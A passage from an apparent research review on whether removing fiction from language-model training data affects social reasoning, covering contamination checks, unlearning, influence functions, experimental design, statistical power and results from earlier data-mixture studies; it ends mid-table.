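Even a perfect classifier would leave a lot of literature in the data, because the web is full of quotations, reviews, plot summaries and fan sites. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of the problem. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. In each passage, GPT-4 had to fill in a character's hidden name, with no other names in the text. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right, and always answering "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book, but averaged about 3% on romances and on Pulitzer Prize nominees.

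GPT-4 did best on books whose sentences appear most often online. The correlation between its score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the scores and the search results, since a famous novel has more copies in book collections and more quotations on websites. The correlation suggests that famous novels would be the hardest to remove, but it doesn't show that web pages alone would make a model memorise a novel.

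A collection's description can mislead too. Google trained its early language model BERT on BookCorpus, whose creators described the collection as free books by unpublished authors. But Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol* in it.

After training, a researcher can check for fiction left in the data by testing whether the model has memorised any novels. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) moved through each book a few characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only 0.5%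 of the time.

If the fiction-free model can recite *1984*, the removal failed, but this check will miss some leaks. Across 200 books and 14 models, Cooper and colleagues found that most models had not memorised most of the books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. A model can evidently train on a novel without being able to recite it, and it may still have learned something about people from it. The removal may therefore have failed even if the model can't recite anything.

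It is therefore better to search the training text as well, and to allow for small differences between copies. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched two very large web collections for long passages that models had reproduced from 81 copyrighted books. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capitalization and punctuation. Passages that models can reproduce are probably quoted more than most, so the figures will overstate how much of an ordinary novel is online.

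Reviews and study guides can teach the same lessons as novels without quoting them. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine thinks Mr Elton is courting her friend Harriet, but he is courting Emma herself. Readers of the novel have to work this out, while a study guide explains it in a sentence. Whether to remove these texts depends on the purpose of the experiment. A court ruling against training on novels would probably leave most reviews and summaries available, so an experiment about the effects of copyright should keep them. An experiment about what a model can learn only from fiction should remove them.

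Text written by other models is another source of leakage. If a model trained on thousands of novels writes the practice conversations for a fiction-free model, the fiction-free model may pick up some of what the other model learned from the novels. Post-training can also leak fiction, because the example answers often include stories and role-play. The researcher should remove obvious fiction from the post-training data, give both models identical post-training, and test them before and after it.

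The training data can also include the stories used in test questions. Chang and colleagues found that GPT models were better at estimating how much time passes in a scene when they had memorised the book. A model trained on novels could have the same advantage on a social-reasoning question based on a famous story, so newly written stories make a fairer test.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can show |
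|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Trains new models with and without the text | What a model lacks if it never had the text |
| Continued training | Trains an existing model further, with or without more of the text | What an extra helping adds |
| Unlearning | Makes an existing model worse at predicting the text | Which abilities get worse at the same time |
| Data attribution | Estimates which training documents shaped the model's answers | Which kinds of text deserve a proper experiment |

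Only training from scratch answers the original question directly, and it is affordable at a small scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so one run at the scale Myntti and colleagues used would take roughly 700 hours on a single modern data-centre chip, or about a day on 30 of them. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on six trillion tokens would take around 175,000 hours on one chip, which is why there is interest in alternatives.

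Continued training takes much less compute, but the starting model has normally been trained on plenty of fiction already. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that text that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. The first billion tokens of novels may therefore have been essential even if training a finished model on another billion makes no difference.

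#### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to undo a model's training on a text by adjusting its parameters to make the text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used it to estimate the effects of 48 datasets on Llama 2 7B. Whenever the model became worse at predicting other kinds of text, they paused the unlearning and retrained it on those until it recovered. They stopped when the target text was as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version had been for the original model.

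Zhao and colleagues checked the method on Wikipedia's articles about mathematics. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, and from 5.4 to 6.1 on history. They take this as a sign that the method is precise, since perplexity rose more on subjects closer to mathematics. However, the near-doubling on physics could mean either that the model's grasp of physics depended on the mathematics articles or that the procedure also damaged related knowledge. The same uncertainty applies to their finding that books are important to many abilities, and their book collection does not separate novels from non-fiction.

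The stopping rule is a bigger problem for an experiment on fiction. A model trained without novels would still predict them far better than it predicts scrambled words, because it would have learned English from the rest of its data. Unlearning novels until the model predicts them no better than scrambled text therefore makes it worse at fiction than if it had never been trained on any, which could exaggerate the effect on other abilities.

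Unlearning can also remove too little. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper cited here as *Position* (2026), considers a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. After unlearning, it might be unable to reproduce any of the solutions but still be better at mathematics than it was before training on them. Similarly, a model might lose the ability to continue a novel but keep everything it learned from the novel about jealousy. Because unlearning can remove too much or too little, both large and small drops in social reasoning are hard to interpret.

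#### Data attribution

Attribution leaves the model as it is. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model's loss on a question q would change if the developers had trained it without a document z:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, the penalty for poor predictions. The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) measure how the loss on the question and the loss on the document respond to small changes in each parameter, and H measures how the loss curves around the model's current parameters. The score is high when a change to the parameters that helps the model predict the document also helps it answer the question. H is too big to calculate for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

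In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took 5.7 million documents from OLMo 3 7B's published training data and estimated each one's influence on the model's performance on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, and on three tests of science and academic knowledge. They then averaged these estimates within each of the 576 combinations of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats.

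The pattern for SocialIQA looked very different from the other three. The topics Literature and Social Life helped only with SocialIQA, but the Creative Writing format, which includes the short stories and novel chapters, was close to neutral. The most helpful combination was pages that WebOrganizer had labelled as both literature and customer support. These pages contained a lot of dialogue and averaged 245 words, so they are very unlikely to be novels. If the scores are right, they are stronger evidence that conversational text matters for social reasoning than that fiction does.

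To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues unlearned the most influential documents in each topic and, separately, a random set from the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered SocialIQA by 1.6 points more than unlearning the random ones. On the other three tests, the difference was tiny or in the opposite direction. This is useful evidence that the scores contain some information, but it is partly circular because a high score means roughly that learning the document would improve the model's SocialIQA answers. Unlearning pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, so it should make those answers worse. The test also compares documents within a topic, which doesn't show what would happen to a model that never had the topic. They found similar selective damage in Comma and one other model, but which text was helpful differed between training collections.

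A better check is to retrain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the full text and another after removing every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact about a city. They then picked out test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions traced those answers back to the removed sentences.

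The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences had the pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences every time. For facts it was at most 35%, though many of the other high-ranking sentences were still related to the answer, such as ones that mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, but they deliberately chose properties that should depend on particular sentences. The ability to understand other people presumably depends on a much wider range of text, so there is little reason to expect influence functions to do better on it.

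Their retraining results are also relevant to leakage. Their figures imply that the models trained without the supporting sentences still got more than half of the facts that the full models knew right. Some of these answers were probably lucky multiple-choice guesses, and the filters will have missed some sentences. Still, if a model can often get a fact right without training on sentences that state it, it may well learn social skills without novels that illustrate them.

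Even accurate scores for single documents aren't enough to predict the effect of deleting thousands of documents. Matlin and colleagues, in their paper on steering pretraining, describe an experiment on toxic language by Zachary Coalson and others. Deleting the 10% of documents with the most influence on a small model's toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

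Attribution also takes considerable compute. The study of OLMo 3 used about 37,000 chip-hours, enough for around 50 training runs at the scale Myntti and colleagues used. Attribution is probably most useful here for suggesting which kinds of text to remove in those runs.

### Choosing the refill

If both models are to train on 100 billion tokens, something has to take the place of the missing fiction. This refill affects the result as much as the fiction does:

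measured effect = contribution of the fiction − contribution of the refill.

Suppose that two billion tokens of novels would add 1.0 point to a model's score on a social test, while the same amount of personal blogs would add 0.8 and patents 0.1. (These figures are invented.) Replacing the novels with blogs would then lower the score by 0.2 points, and replacing them with patents would lower it by 0.9. Both results would be correct, but whether a researcher concluded that fiction matters would depend on which replacement they chose.

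The obvious way to replace the removed text is with more of everything else in the original proportions, which is close to what a developer who lost access to novels would do. Memoirs, biographies and personal blogs are better for testing whether it matters that the stories are invented, because they also describe people and their motives. Patents or software manuals would show the combined value of stories and writing about people. A researcher who can afford three models should probably train one with novels, one with memoirs and blogs, and one with more of everything else.

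If the removed text isn't replaced, one model trains on less text than the other. This hardly matters when 2% of the data is missing, but with 20% missing it would be difficult to tell whether a difference between the models came from removing fiction or from training on less text.

Replacing the removed text with whatever has the best reputation would be a mistake. When Wettig and colleagues adjusted the mix of formats to improve scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, both scores rose, but the SocialIQA score fell from 49.9 to 47.4, even though they had not set out to remove fiction. If tutorials and academic writing replace the fiction, the model might do worse on social questions partly because of the tutorials.

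Replacing 2% of the training text may have an effect too small to detect, so it makes sense to train more models with, say, 10% and 20% fiction. If fiction helps, scores should generally rise with its share, at least up to a point. A steady rise across several models is more convincing than a single difference between two. It would also give an idea of how much the ordinary 2% contributes, but only a rough one, because a model probably learns more from the first few thousand novels than from the last few thousand.

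### Crossing fiction with dialogue

Removing novels also removes dialogue, which made up more than a third of the text in the novels that Egbert and Mahlberg studied. If a model trained without novels is worse at social reasoning, the cause could be the loss of dialogue or the loss of narration that describes characters' thoughts.

A two-by-two factorial design can separate the effects of fiction and dialogue. It requires four models: one trained on both kinds of text, one without fiction, one without dialogue, and one without either. The invented scores below illustrate why the fourth model is worth training.

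| | Dialogue kept | Dialogue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction kept | 60 | 58 |
| Fiction removed | 59 | 52 |

Removing fiction alone lowers the score by one point, and removing dialogue alone lowers it by two. Removing both lowers it by eight, not the three that a researcher who ran only the separate experiments might expect. Fiction and dialogue can substitute for each other here, so most of the drop appears only when both are removed.

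The interaction measures this. If Y(F, D) is the score of the model with both fiction and dialogue, Y(0, D) the score without fiction, Y(F, 0) the score without dialogue and Y(0, 0) the score without either, then

interaction = [Y(F, D) − Y(0, D)] − [Y(F, 0) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is how much fiction helps when the training data also includes dialogue, and the second is how much it helps without dialogue. In the example, the interaction is (60 − 59) − (58 − 52) = −5. A result near zero would mean the two effects add up. A positive result would mean each kind of text is more useful alongside the other, perhaps because narration explains what people are thinking when they talk as they do on forums.

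The four models are difficult to build because film scripts and most novels are both fiction and dialogue. If the researcher counts them as fiction, the model "without dialogue" still trains on plenty of invented conversation. Cutting the quoted speech out of novels would leave broken text unlike anything a developer would use. A cleaner approach is to leave dialogue-heavy fiction out of the training data for all four models. "Fiction" then means stories and chapters that are nearly all narration, and "dialogue" means real conversation from forums and transcripts. A fifth model can be trained with the scripts and dialogue-heavy novels included to measure their effect.

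The fiction and dialogue removed should be the same size, say 5% of the tokens each, and should be replaced with the same kind of text. The model trained without either then receives twice as much replacement text as the models that lack only one. If the second half of that text is less useful than the first, the effect will look like an interaction between fiction and dialogue. Using very varied replacement text makes this less likely.

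Using a two-by-two design for the tests as well as the training data would make the results easier to interpret. Matlin and colleagues used one when they traced the sources of OLMo 3's abilities, comparing social with scientific subjects and reasoning with knowledge. All the models in a removal experiment should likewise take some tests unrelated to people. If a model trained without novels loses three points on social questions and three on chemistry, removing the novels has made it worse overall, not specifically at social reasoning.

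### Checking that the test can detect the effect

Suppose the model without fiction scores two points lower on SocialIQA. This could easily be chance. The test has about 1,950 questions, and for a model that gets 45% of them right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its score) is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,950) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two independently scored models is √2 times that of a single model's score, or about 1.6 points. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so the measured difference must be about 3 points to be statistically significant. An experiment would miss a true effect of exactly that size half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. The true effect has to be about 4.5 points for an 80% chance of detection.

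A test with few questions can reveal only large differences between models. With 200 questions, the models' scores would have to differ by nearly 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. For a one-point difference to be significant, the test would need about 19,000 questions.

Paired scoring can detect smaller differences with the same test. It compares two models question by question and counts only the questions that exactly one of them got right. If b is the number that only the first model got right and c is the number that only the second got right, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(b + c) / n, where n is the total number of questions. At 45% accuracy, two unrelated models would disagree on about half of the questions. Models that share 98% of their training text should agree far more often. If they disagree on only a fifth of the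 questions, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the threshold to about 2 points.

Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. Models start from random parameters and usually see their training text in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Social skills can also fluctuate within a single run. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2's score on a grammar test passed 80% after only 0.05% of its training and then stayed stable, while its theory-of-mind scores kept fluctuating.

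If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, two models trained on the same text will differ by more than two points about one time in six. Averaging over more runs makes such chance differences rarer, which adding test questions can't do. With five runs in each group, the averages would differ by more than two points by chance only about once in 600 experiments. Averaging the scores from several late checkpoints in each run should also smooth out some of the fluctuation, but it can't replace separate runs.

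Pairing comparisons and repeating them can together reveal quite small effects. In their unlearning check, Matlin and colleagues made 72 paired comparisons, from 24 topics with three random seeds each. They estimated an effect of 1.6 points on SocialIQA, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.2. A single comparison of two independently scored models could not have distinguished 1.6 points from chance.

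An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it combines the chance errors of four scores. With independent scoring on SocialIQA, its standard error is about 2.3 points, so it would have to reach 4.4 points to pass the threshold. The invented interaction of −5 above would barely pass. A researcher on a tight budget may have to choose between testing the interaction properly and testing several refills.

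A test also needs room for scores to fall, which SocialIQA did not give the smallest models in the Common Pile experiments. Before the main experiment, it's worth giving the test to an existing small model and a much better one to see whether the better one scores clearly higher.

Finally, the researcher should name the main test in advance. Measuring theory of mind, moral judgement, persona consistency and sycophancy could easily take 20 tests. At the 95% confidence threshold, about one of the 20 would show a statistically significant effect even if removing fiction made no difference.

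### Other differences between the models

Fiction differs from most web text in ways unrelated to characters or plots, and any of these differences could change a model's scores.

Published novels have been edited, unlike much of the web. If well-edited prose makes better models, removing novels could do damage that adding well-edited histories would repair. The researcher can replace the novels with text of similar quality, but should not rely on an automatic filter to judge that quality, because a filter that scores text for educational value will probably rate a chemistry worksheet above a good short story.

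A novel is far longer than a typical web page. Long documents give a model practice at connecting a sentence with something that happened many pages earlier, which helps with tracking what a character knows but also with following a legal argument. Biographies and narrative histories are good replacements for novels because they are long too. Myntti and colleagues left out documents of more than about 300,000 words because of hardware limits, and also left out those under 200 characters. Alternatively, the researcher can cut all the text into pieces of the same length, but this removes long-range connections, which may be one of the benefits of training on novels.

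The removed fiction and the non-fiction that replaces it should date from the same period, which is easy to overlook. If the fiction comes from Project Gutenberg and the replacement from recent blogs, the experiment also compares nineteenth-century writing with twenty-first-century writing. A model trained without the novels might then do better simply because the blogs, like the test questions, mention phones and flatmates. Researchers who use old fiction should also run a separate comparison with modern fiction if they can get it legally.

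Small collections may have to be repeated to fill the training budget. Myntti and colleagues had only 32 billion tokens in the Spoken register, so the model they trained on it went through the text 3.1 times. They cite earlier research in which up to four passes did little harm. The song lyrics and poems came to only 20 billion tokens, which means about five passes. An experiment that repeats its fiction four times and uses the replacement text once will confuse the value of fiction with the harm from repetition, so both should get the same number of passes.

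Model size is the hardest of these to deal with, because the affordable experiments are all small. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may be too weak to learn much about false beliefs from any text, in which case removing novels would appear harmless. A much larger model might learn more from novels, or it might learn the same things from blogs and news reports and not need novels. Running the experiment at two or three sizes would show whether the effect of removing novels grows or shrinks as models get larger, but that trend could still change well before models reach commercial size.

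## What register and book experiments have found

Several research groups have changed the mix of registers or books in a model's training text and measured the result. Their experiments give a fair idea of how novels, blogs and forums affect a model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, grammar and common sense. They show much less about how these texts affect a model's understanding of other people, because few included a social test and none checked whether a model could follow a character's false belief.

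### Single registers and mixtures of web text

Myntti and colleagues compared 19 models that differed only in their training text. Each had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Twelve were each trained on a single register, or kind, of web text, five on mixtures, and two on ordinary unsorted web text. The table gives the final average scores on nine multiple-choice tests for most of the single-register models and for one model trained on unsorted text. After 2 billion tokens, every model averaged between 32% and 35%.

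| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5 |
| Unsorted web text | 45.7 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7 |
| How-to-Instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative (news, blogs) | 44.1 |
| Informational Description | 43.7 |
| Interactive Discussion (forums) | 43.1 |
| Spoken (interviews, speeches) | 42.2 |
| News only | 41.8 |
| Informational Persuasion (advertising) | 39.3 |
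| Lyrical (song lyrics, poems) | 35.8 |

Variety helps, since training on unsorted text gave better results than training on any single main register. Training on lyrics and poems gave the worst results, but none of the nine tests measures the qualities that matter in poetry.

The Narrative model did well on SocialIQA and on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. In "Maria lent Beth her notes because she had missed the lecture" (a made-up example), the reader has to work out that Beth is the one who missed it. The model barely beat random guessing on the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge.

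The Narrative register contains hardly any fiction, so the Narrative model's results do not establish that fiction teaches social reasoning. About three quarters of the Narrative text that Myntti and colleagues had available was news, and the model trained only on news did worse than the Narrative model on SocialIQA. The text that helped was probably in the remaining quarter, which is mostly blogs and other accounts of real events.

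The SocialIQA scores also hardly moved. The largest gains between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens were about three points, close to the smallest difference that a single comparison on this test can distinguish from chance, and Myntti and colleagues trained each model only once. The Narrative model gained that much, and so did a model trained on pages that combine instructions with information, such as a guide that also explains its subject. If those pages raise SocialIQA scores as much as blogs and news do, either the test needs little knowledge of people or such knowledge is available almost everywhere.

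The Opinion model was among the better ones on SocialIQA, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. People who write reviews and opinion blogs explain what they wanted, what they expected and why they were disappointed. Their writing is neither fiction nor dialogue but still seems to help with social questions, which fits the idea that fiction is redundant.

Myntti and colleagues then built mixtures by adding one register at a time, always in equal shares:

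| Mixture | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions, and pages that instruct and inform | 46.6 |
| The same plus Opinion | 47.5 |
| The same plus Opinion and Narrative | 47.2 |
| The same plus Opinion, Narrative and Interactive Discussion | 46.4 |
| All of these plus Spoken | 46.5 |

Adding forum discussion lowered the average by 0.9 points. But the threads made up a sixth of the text, which cut each of the other five kinds from a fifth to a sixth. The fall therefore shows that threads were less useful for these tests than the how-to guides, descriptions and reviews they displaced, not that threads damage a model. Myntti and colleagues also attribute lower scores to the Spoken register, but adding it raised the average by 0.1 points.

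Based on this result, a developer who cares about science questions could reasonably use fewer forum threads, but it offers almost no guidance to someone who wants a model to follow a quarrel between two friends. Eight of the nine tests have little to do with how people treat one another, and scores on the ninth barely changed with training.

### Early experiments on books

The first experiments on books removed all of them together, and are now mainly of historical interest. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) divided the Pile, a large text collection used to train many early open models, into nine domains. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole collection and nine more that each left out a different domain. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets.

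Removing books, which supplied about 7% of the text, lowered scores by 2.8% on average and by 6.5% on commonsense questions. Only removing Common Crawl, a general web collection four times as large, lowered scores more. The drop on commonsense questions is not strong evidence that books teach common sense, because removing sources with no obvious connection to everyday life had a similar effect. Removing biomedical papers lowered the commonsense score by 5.9%, and removing computer code lowered it by 5.8%.

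All nine removals lowered the commonsense score. Even removing a small "social" domain, with 1% of the text, lowered it by 3.5%, though the overall average rose slightly. Longpre and colleagues didn't replace the text they removed, and they trained each model only once. If the model trained on the full collection happened to do unusually well on common sense, every removal would look harmful. Books may still matter more than code, but a difference of 0.7 percentage points isn't evidence that they do.

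Models trained without books also produced less toxic text and were worse at recognising it. The Pile's books contained much more profane and sexual language than its other domains. A model trained on fewer insults may be less able to tell when somebody is being insulting.

Zhao and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn its books, and 16 of the 19 abilities they measured declined by more than the average across all their datasets. They therefore recommend including as many books as possible. But unlearning shell scripts, which are short programs for controlling an operating system, also had an above-average effect on 14 of the 19. Shell scripts seem unlikely to be almost as important as books for so many abilities, so the procedure probably does some general damage whichever text it targets. If so, the result for books is partly an effect of the method.

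### Fiction, non-fiction and newspapers in Norway

A Norwegian project finally separated novels from other books. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their works, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much the works contribute to a model. The library was unusually well placed to do this because it has digitised nearly every book in Norwegian. Researchers at the library and two universities published the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024).

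The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, code and older books, leaving out the books and newspapers that publishers control. They then made nine copies and trained each for another 10,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens, on a different selection of the works they had left out. Because this is continued training, it measures only the effect of adding more fiction.

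The books were sorted into fiction and non-fiction using library records and, where those were incomplete, a classifier with 98% accuracy. About a quarter of the books are fiction, a much larger share than on the web, so if the classifier recognises both kinds equally well, roughly 94% of the books it labels as fiction really are fiction.

The researchers grouped 28 tasks into nine skills, scored each skill out of 100 and added the scores. The total fell by 1.40% with fiction, but rose by 3.22% with non-fiction books and by 6.37% with newspapers. The separate skills give a rather different picture:

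| Skill | Before | Fiction | Non-fiction books | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
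| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 | 440.4 |

The whole advantage of newspapers comes from translation and Norwegian language skills, the latter covering comma placement, grammar correction and idioms. Without these two skills, the totals out of 700 are 334 for the original model, 330 with fiction, 336 with non-fiction and 329 with newspapers. Fiction then does about as well as newspapers, and neither makes much difference. Well-edited newspapers may be very good for learning comma placement, but this has no bearing on whether novels help a model understand people.

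The comparison with the original model also makes the added text look more harmful than it probably was. Reading comprehension and summarisation got worse in all nine copies, whatever text they were trained on, probably because long training on one kind of text makes a model lose some of what it learned from the original mixture. De la Rosa and colleagues didn't train a tenth copy on more of that mixture, which would have shown how much of each change came from the kind of text. Comparing fiction with non-fiction is therefore safer. Training on fiction gave better results than training on non-fiction for common sense, reading comprehension, and variation and readability, and worse results for the other six skills.

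#### Repetition

All the copies trained for the same number of steps, but the fiction set contained 5.3 billion words, compared with 9.0 billion in the newspapers and 12.4 billion in the non-fiction books. The fiction model therefore repeated its text 2.3 times as often as the non-fiction model and 1.7 times as often as the newspaper model. Judging by the number of tokens per word in the team's main training runs, the fiction model was trained on its novels roughly four or five times, and the non-fiction model on its books about twice. Repetition starts to become a concern at around four or five passes.

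The translated books give some support to this explanation. At 4.7 billion words, they were the smallest set, so training repeated them even more often. The resulting model's total of 409.5 was also below the original model's, although the paper's text describes fiction as the only set with a negative effect. Books originally written in Norwegian, with 13.4 billion words, raised the total by more than 3%.

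The two smallest sets were thus the only two that lowered the score. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the drops, because translated books may well include more novels than Norwegian originals do. Repetition also can't explain all the results, since the newspaper model repeated its text more often than the non-fiction model and still got a higher total. Training each copy on 5 billion words of its own kind of text would have shown whether repetition was the cause, with fairly little compute.

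#### Relevance to social reasoning

None of the 28 tasks measures theory of mind, persona consistency or sycophancy. A Norwegian version of CommonsenseQA probably comes closest to social reasoning, because some of its questions involve what people want or usually do. The fairness tests check for prejudice about race, gender, religion and similar attributes, and in the sentiment tests the model classifies professional reviews as positive or negative.

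On common sense, fiction raised the score by 1.5 points and newspapers lowered it by 2.1. The translated books raised it by 3.5, more than any other set. These results are consistent in direction with the original hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. De la Rosa and colleagues trained one model per set, and for each task they reported the best result from several prompts and several numbers of worked examples, which makes the scores more subject to chance. Novelists could object to a payment scheme based on the total score, which would give their work a negative value because it does little for translation and grammar.

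The gain in variation and readability was the largest for any of the nine sets. De la Rosa and colleagues interpret it as more diverse writing, and less repetition would be useful in a chatbot. But the score also depends on sentence length and the proportion of long words. Characters in novels tend to speak in short sentences, so part of the gain may reflect simpler prose.

The project also tested whether post-training makes up for missing text. A second model, trained from scratch on a corpus that included the copyrighted works, scored 27.9 points higher than the model trained without them. After both were tuned on nearly 5,000 example instructions, the gap was 13.0 points. Another pair started from a model already trained largely on English, and the gap between them was 2.7 points before instruction tuning and 0.5 after.

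This gives some support to the view that post-training can supply what pretraining lacked. However, novels made up only about a fifth of the copyrighted text, and the researchers didn't instruction-tune the model whose only extra data was fiction. A few thousand instructions can evidently teach a model to translate and correct grammar, but it's unclear whether they can also teach it to notice that somebody is embarrassed.

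### Knowledge of particular books

Removing novels from the pretraining data certainly reduces a model's knowledge of those novels. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj estimated the effect in *Cloze Encounters* (2025), using Books3, the collection of about 170,000 pirated books that Reisner examined. They tested several leading models on nearly 13,000 books, some in the collection and some not. The models had to fill in a character's missing name, as in the experiment by Chang and colleagues.

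Popular books are more likely to be in Books3, a pirate collection, and also to be quoted across the web, so a simple comparison of included and excluded books would exaggerate the effect of Books3. Jia and Nagaraj instead used the collection's uneven coverage of publication years. They assume that a book's publication year affects how well a model knows it only by changing its chance of being in Books3. They found that inclusion made models significantly better at filling in names, especially for less popular books. This makes sense because a model can learn about a famous novel from many other pages, while the full text may be almost its only source for an obscure one.

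None of this measures social skill, because success depends on recognising the book. The researcher who got every name wrong in Chang's experiment presumably understood people well. A model could fail to recall the characters' names in a thousand romances and still explain why somebody might pretend not to be jealous, or recall every name and be unable to explain it.

### Literature and forums in Québec French

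The experiment closest in form to a proper removal test concerns a dialect. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) gave existing models a little more training on text from Québec, with sources that included public-domain literature, Wikipedia, news, transcribed speech, internet forums and social media. They removed one source at a time, replaced it with text from the remaining sources so that every model still trained on 30 million tokens, and repeated each run three times.

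The main results come from CroissantLLM, a small model trained on French and English. In the "regional expressions" test, the model chooses the meaning of a Québec expression from ten definitions. The other two tests use standard French. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in the other, it identifies whether a film review is positive.

| Training text | Regional expressions | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
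|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.5 | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| All sources | 33.7 | 40.5 | 53.1 |
| Without literature | 28.3 | 35.2 | 50.8 |
| Without Wikipedia | 33.8 | 40.3 | 57.3 |
| Without news | 34.8 | 45.8 | 53.5 |
| Without forums and social media | 34.9 | 41.9 | 65.0 |
| Without speech and video comments | 33.7 | 39.7 | 52.9 |

Removing literature reversed nearly all the progress on regional expressions. The score fell by 5.4 points on a test of 4,633 questions, far more than chance would normally produce. Literature made up less than a fifth of the corpus, and removing Wikipedia, which was twice as large, made no difference. Khan and colleagues suspect that older Québec literature contains many traditional expressions that seldom appear in encyclopedias, news or recent online conversation.

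Reading comprehension also fell without literature, by 5.3 points, but that test has only 178 questions, so the drop may be noise. All the models scored much lower on it than they had before the extra training. Grammar scores changed by less than a point whichever source was missing.

The results for conversation depend on the test. Removing forums and social media left the score on regional expressions intact and raised the film-review score by 11.9 points. When Khan and colleagues gave nine models only informal text, eight got worse at Québec expressions, and the average score fell by 4.0 points. Yet all nine got better at standard French expressions, by 5.0 points on average, on a test with the same format. A researcher who ran only one of these two tests could have concluded that informal text helps or harms a model's understanding of figurative language, depending on the test chosen.

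The model's success at predicting text was also misleading. Removing literature from CroissantLLM's training data improved its perplexity on Québec French from 15.9 to 10.5, the best result of any version, but left it with the worst knowledge of regional expressions of any version with a source removed. Khan and colleagues think that removing literature made the remaining text easier to predict. A model trained without fiction could similarly get a better average perplexity merely because the test text no longer includes novels.

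This is the clearest evidence so far that literature can contribute something other text doesn't easily replace. But it contributed vocabulary, and learning what an old expression means is very different from working out what a character believes. The benefit also depended on the model. Even the most helpful mixture, which used only literature, Wikipedia and news, lowered the expression scores of the two models that had done best beforehand, by 1.4 and 2.2 points. Khan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which limits how much a large model can learn. The stronger models may also have already learned most of the expressions.

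### Models trained only on conversation

A few researchers have trained very small models only on dialogue, the opposite of removing it. Much of their work comes from BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes the original training collection of up to 100 million words. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, including many film subtitles, and the rest came from children's stories, older books and Wikipedia.

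For the 2025 competition, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers (*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, 2025). They split the transcripts into groups of three turns with at least two speakers and kept the speaker labels. The table compares their model with one the competition's organisers trained on the mixed collection.

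| Test | Dialogue only (%) | Mixed text (%) |
|---|---|---|
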